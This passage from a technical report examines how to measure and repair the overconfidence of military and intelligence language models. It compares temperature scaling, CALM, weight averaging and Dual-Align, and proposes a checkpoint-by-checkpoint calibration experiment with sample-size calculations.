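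The records would also need to include the raw reporting that analysts used, since a finished report leaves out some of the evidence behind its judgments. Questions would have to be precise enough to resolve. In the Canadian study, about 20% of the numeric forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because of loose wording. Someone other than the original analyst should judge the outcomes. The test questions should come from a later period than both the training questions and the starting model's release.

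Dataset size is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The Canadian unit produced 1,514 usable forecasts in about six years, and at that rate it would need roughly 40 years to reach the 10,000 real questions that Turtel and colleagues used. Agencies could pool their records or add public geopolitical questions. A smaller collection would still be enough to fit a one-number correction like the one Mandel and Barnes tested, and Xiao and colleagues used only 3,000 exam questions in their SFT repair. But forecasts are noisier than exam answers, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding a model for one realized outcome can also teach it to rationalize that outcome.

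Questions about hidden facts would remain underrepresented no matter how long the agency collected records. The agency learns the answers only when a source defects, a unit is photographed again or a government admits what it did, and those questions may be easier than the ones whose answers stay secret. A model could be well calibrated on every question the agency can score and still be overconfident about the rest.

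## What can be tested and repaired without the base model

A buyer who has only the delivered model can measure its calibration and often repair much of the error. Measuring how much the vendor's preference tuning worsened calibration requires a comparison with the base model. The table sorts tests and repairs by the access they need, and each row adds to the options in the rows above it.

| Access | What the buyer can measure | What the buyer can use as a repair |
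|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | Calibration of stated confidence | Relabeling of stated confidence |
| Token probabilities | Calibration of token confidence | Temperature scaling |
| Weights of the delivered model | Effect of the buyer's own fine-tuning | Calibration-aware fine-tuning, CALM |
| Weights of the base model | Total effect of the vendor's tuning | Weight averaging, Dual-Align |
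| A checkpoint from every stage | Effect of each training stage | Retraining from an earlier stage |

### What each level of access can show

To test the delivered model's calibration, a buyer needs questions with known answers, in the format analysts will use. The results are enough to decide how far to trust a "90% sure" answer, because the analyst faces the same risk whatever caused the error.

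A buyer can measure the effect of its own fine-tuning by asking the model the same questions before and after. This also works for a hosted model that the buyer fine-tunes through the provider's service. The buyer should run the first test early and keep the results, since the provider may withdraw the original version.

The effect of the vendor's tuning is harder to determine. Suppose the delivered model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 on a buyer's questions. The base model might have had an ECE of 0.03, in which case tuning added 0.12. Or the base model might already have had an ECE of 0.15 because the questions were unlike anything in its training text. The buyer would measure the same ECE in both cases, but moving the delivered model back toward the base model would help only in the first.

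A vendor that keeps its base model private can still run the buyer's questions on both the base and tuned models and report the results. The buyer can repeat the test on the tuned model. If the results match the vendor's, the base model's figures become more believable, though still unverified. For classified questions, this works only if the vendor has cleared staff and systems.

A buyer can use an open pair of base and tuned models as a stand-in, but the result depends heavily on which pair they pick. On MMLU-Pro, tuning raised ECE by 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.62 in Gemma-3-4B. A pair from the same developer would be a better guide, but OpenAI released no base version of gpt-oss, so a stand-in for EdgeRunner 20B would have to come from another company.

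### Repairs that need only the delivered model

A buyer who can see only the model's written answers can still relabel its stated confidence. If answers marked "90%" are right 70% of the time on a large set of test questions, the software can show analysts 70% instead. This corrects the average but doesn't help analysts decide which of those answers to check.

Temperature scaling needs token probabilities and questions with known answers. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, a short round of SFT on exam questions, needs questions with known answers and the model's weights. It worked well when Xiao and colleagues tested it, but failed in three of four models when Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment.

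#### CALM

Jin and colleagues ran that repetition as a comparison for their own method, CALM, which also changes the weights. Instead of one temperature for every output score, CALM gives each token $y$ in the vocabulary its own multiplier $d_y$ and shift $l_y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(d_y z_y + l_y)}{\sum_j \exp(d_j z_j + l_j)}$$

Here $z_y$ is the model's output score for the token. If every multiplier is $1/T$ and every shift is zero, this is temperature scaling with temperature $T$.

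CALM lowers log loss on training questions and answers, as ordinary SFT does, while raising the entropy of the model's predictions on a separate set of prompts, which need no answers. Before each update, it takes a few trial steps on log loss alone to see how low the loss could go. If raising entropy would leave the loss too far above that level, it corrects the update.

The correction matters because a model can get a low ECE by becoming much less accurate. When Jin and colleagues alternated between the two goals without the correction, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.092, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 25.8%, about the same as random guessing among four options.

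They compared CALM with temperature scaling in two situations. In one, the methods used Alpaca, the general collection of instructions, and were tested on exam questions. In the other, the methods could use exam questions from the same collection as the test. The table gives the ECE on exam questions.

| Model | Untreated | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca | Temperature, exam questions | CALM, exam questions |
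|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

Given labeled questions like those in the test, temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models. It also takes far less compute and can't lower accuracy. Given only Alpaca data, CALM did better on three models, and temperature scaling left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than no treatment. A defense buyer with labeled answers to the questions its analysts ask should therefore start with temperature scaling. CALM is worth trying when the only available training data comes from another field.

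CALM also has drawbacks that its low ECEs don't reflect. Llama's average accuracy on five tests of language and common sense fell by 5.8 percentage points after training on Alpaca. The entropy goal needs no answers, but Jin and colleagues chose each method's settings to minimize ECE, and measuring ECE requires labeled questions. A buyer without labeled questions would have to guess the settings and couldn't check the result.

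CALM lowered average ECE from 0.085 to 0.067 on free-text questions when the models were trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA. Nearly all of the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral, and the other two models barely changed.

### Repairs that need the base model

#### Weight averaging

A tuned model has the same structure as its base model, so every weight has a value before tuning and a value after it. Hu and colleagues mix the two:

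$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Mixing gives the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. The main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but both versions gave nearly the same ECEs on Gemma-3-12B. Mixing requires no training data or GPU, though choosing a good $\lambda$ requires some test questions.

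The clearest recovery of calibration was in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the score on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions.

| $\lambda$ | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 31.5% | 0.058 | 0.059 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 31.1% | 0.075 | 0.049 | 23.7% |
| 0.7 | 33.0% | 0.065 | 0.054 | 28.8% |
| 0.9 | 32.4% | 0.080 | 0.064 | 39.2% |
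| 1 (tuned) | 29.1% | 0.320 | 0.191 | 73.0% |

At $\lambda = 0.7$, the mixture was more accurate on GPQA than either parent and almost as well calibrated as the base model. The accuracy gain is less certain than the calibration gain, because 0.7 was the best of nine settings on the same questions. All nine had a GPQA ECE of 0.080 or less, so the improvement in calibration doesn't depend on choosing 0.7.

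The mixture also lost much of the tuned model's usefulness. It followed instructions 28.8% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the tuned model, a difference an analyst would notice when asking for a three-paragraph summary in a set format. Its accuracy on hard competition mathematics was 13.0%, down from the tuned model's 19.9%.

The jump between 0.9 and 1 in Llama is suspicious. Replacing a tenth of the tuned weights removed more than 90% of the calibration loss on GPQA and nearly halved instruction following. In Gemma-3-12B, the same step removed only 23% of the loss on GPQA and left instruction following almost unchanged. Llama's tuned weights may be unusually sensitive to mixing. But if the mixtures answered without the chat template and the tuned model with it, some of the jump would come from the difference in prompts. Hu and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's prompting settings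 and don't say which models received a template.

The trade-off is smaller in the largest model tested. At $\lambda = 0.8$, Gemma-3-27B followed instructions 75.6% of the time, down from 80.6%, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 47.8% to 50.6%. Its ECE on that test fell from 0.478 to 0.312, which still leaves the model badly overconfident. A buyer could reduce the remaining error by applying temperature scaling to the mixture.

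Mixing in base weights can also undo safety training. Hu and colleagues measured this on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer.

| Model | Tuned | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.4 | 58.2 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

Mixing in even a tenth of the base weights removed most of the safety gain in Gemma and all of it in Qwen. Most of the Qwen mixtures scored about two points below the base model on the safety test, although Hu and colleagues say that no mixture is less safe than the base model. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little. Hu and colleagues didn't run either test on Llama, so it is unknown whether its low ECE came with a loss of safety.

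Averaging a defense model with the original base model would probably also dilute its military knowledge, since the base model never had the extra training. A developer could instead average the final model with its own checkpoint from after continued pretraining, which was already trained on the manuals. A buyer who fine-tunes a delivered model could average the versions from before and after that fine-tuning, which might undo calibration damage from the buyer's own training but not the vendor's. None of the studies described here measured how either approach affects calibration.

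#### Dual-Align

Luo and colleagues built Dual-Align on their layer-by-layer comparison of base and tuned models. It runs both models on unlabeled questions and fits a single temperature, using the base model's uncertainty as the target.

Copying the base model's probabilities makes sense when the two models choose the same answer, but it can make the tuned model underconfident when they disagree. Suppose military training has taught a model to answer a certain kind of question correctly 85% of the time, while its base model gives those answers a probability of only 30%. A temperature that lowered the tuned model's confidence toward 30% would put it far below the model's accuracy. An earlier method called DACA therefore discards the questions on which the models disagree.

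Dual-Align keeps those questions but changes what it tries to match. For each question, it minimizes

$$(1-w)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned},\tau}\big) + w\,\big(S_{\text{tuned},\tau} - S_{\text{base}}\big)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $p$ is a model's final probabilities for the answer options. The weight $w$ is the largest jump in the difference between the two models' predictions from one layer to the next. $S$ is an entropy that measures how evenly a model's support for its predicted answer is spread over the layers from that jump onward. When the models separate abruptly, $w$ is larger, so the fit depends less on the base model's answer and more on how the base model's support builds up across layers.

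On MMLU, Dual-Align reduced the ECE of the tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 0.108 to 0.029. DACA reduced it to 0.078, and a temperature fitted with the correct answers reduced it to 0.015. Both parts of the formula contributed, since matching only the final probabilities left an ECE of 0.103 and matching only the layer entropy left 0.061. On medical exam questions, Dual-Align reduced the same model's ECE from 0.169 to 0.047, and a temperature fitted with the correct answers reduced it to 0.016.

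Results were worse for Gemma-3-27B. Its ECE on the medical questions fell from 0.371 to 0.129, almost twice the 0.069 achieved with labeled questions. Luo and colleagues also offer a proof that matching the layer entropy limits calibration error, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments because it assumes that the right temperature for each question depends only on the base model's layer entropy.

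Dual-Align may appeal to a defense buyer because it could be fitted on real questions whose answers nobody knows yet. But it inherits the base model's mistakes. If the base model is overconfident about an adversary's plans, the fitted temperature will preserve that overconfidence, and only questions with known answers can reveal it. The fitting and test questions in these experiments also came from the same benchmark, so the results don't show whether the temperature would work in another field.

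Dual-Align needs the base model only while fitting the temperature, so a vendor could run the procedure privately and give the buyer only the fitted value. With weight averaging, the vendor could similarly deliver the averaged model and keep the base weights private.

### A test of every training stage

The missing experiment is to ask a defense model the same questions after each stage of its training. Salute-LLM is the best candidate because Park and colleagues saved and scored a model at every stage. Their planned release to approved researchers would make the experiment possible if it includes the intermediate checkpoints, but they don't say whether it will. Despite its name, "Salute-8B-Base" has already been through continued pretraining on military text. The true base model is Qwen3-8B-Base, which Alibaba has published.

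The experiment would have five steps:

1. Collect four checkpoints: Qwen3-8B-Base, then the models after continued pretraining, SFT and DPO.
2. Prepare three sets of questions, on doctrine, on intelligence, and on matters that no model could know.
3. Put every question to every checkpoint with the same plain prompt and worked examples. Then repeat the test on the last two checkpoints in their chat template, to separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.
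4. Record the probability of each answer option. In a new conversation, ask how likely the chosen answer is to be correct.
5. For each checkpoint and question set, report accuracy, the overconfidence gap, ECE, and the number and share of wrong answers among those given with at least 95% confidence.

#### Choosing the questions

The SALUTE test has 648 multiple-choice questions on doctrine and 325 on defense news, so it could supply the doctrine set. But GPT-5 screened the questions and kept only those it judged answerable from the source passage and reasonably difficult. The test therefore contains no unanswerable questions, and a model's error rate on it may differ from its error rate in everyday use.

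The news questions can't replace an intelligence set, because their answers appear in published articles. Intelligence questions should have deadlines and outcomes that came after all the training data. The SALUTE collection includes sources gathered up to March 2026, so the events should have happened after that.

For the unanswerable set, a tester could invent a military exercise, ask which of four call signs its headquarters used, and pick the "correct" one at random. No model can average more than 25% accuracy on such questions, so a calibrated one gives each option a probability of about 25%. A model that gives one option 90% has an overconfidence gap of 0.65. The tester should also ask for written answers and count how often the model answers with a call sign instead of "I don't know."

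#### Interpreting changes between stages

Suppose the overconfidence gap is 0.01 in the base model, 0.02 after continued pretraining, 0.04 after SFT and 0.10 after DPO. DPO would then account for two-thirds of the total increase. That wouldn't show that military preference data caused DPO's share, because about 94% of Salute-LLM's preference pairs had nothing to do with defense.

Another run of SFT and DPO with the defense examples removed would separate the effect of the subject matter from that of the training method. If the gap grows just as much, the defense examples are not the cause. Park and colleagues already trained versions that skip continued pretraining, and comparing those with the full series would show whether continued pretraining on doctrine changes the outcome.

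Accuracy will change between stages too, so the tester should also report ECE as a share of the error rate.

#### How many questions it takes

The 95% margin of error for an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ questions is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Salute-LLM answered 86% of 973 questions correctly, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points either way. EdgeRunner 20B's combat arms test has 180 questions, so the margin would be 5.8 points at an assumed accuracy of 80%. Reducing Salute-LLM's margin to one point would take about 4,600 questions.

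When a model is nearly always certain, its mean confidence hardly varies, so its overconfidence gap has about the same margin of error as its accuracy. If Salute-LLM's gap is between 0.07 and 0.11, as its training recipe suggests, a test of 973 questions would be enough to detect it clearly. With only 180 questions, a gap of 0.07 would barely be distinguishable from chance.

Measuring ECE reliably takes more questions than measuring the gap, because ECE adds up the absolute errors in every bin, so random errors accumulate instead of canceling. With 973 questions in ten equal bins and 86% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of up to about 0.03. With 180 questions and 80% accuracy, the figure rises to about 0.075. A tester can estimate this value by simulation. Each run marks every answer right with a probability equal to the model's confidence and calculates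 the ECE, and the tester repeats this many times. Only an ECE well above the simulated values is evidence of miscalibration.

Asking every checkpoint the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. DPO gave Salute-LLM a net gain of nine correct answers. If it corrected 40 answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, the gain is 0.9 percentage points with a margin of error of 1.7 points. With two separate sets of 973 questions, the margin would have been 3.1 points. Using the same questions also narrows the margin of error for a change in the overconfidence gap.

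Small subsets still give imprecise estimates. The SALUTE category closest to an analyst's work, on which factors and uncertainties to examine, has only 69 multiple-choice questions, so at 86% accuracy the margin of error is 8.2 points. The error rate among high-confidence answers is even harder to estimate. If a model gives 100 answers with at least 95% confidence and all are right, its true error rate at that confidence level could still be as high as 3%.

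These calculations also assume that the questions are independent, which intelligence questions rarely are. Fifty questions about the same border crisis may all depend on a single government decision, and a model that misjudges it could get most of them wrong. A tester should therefore spread the questions over many unrelated events and calculate the margin of error by event rather than by question.
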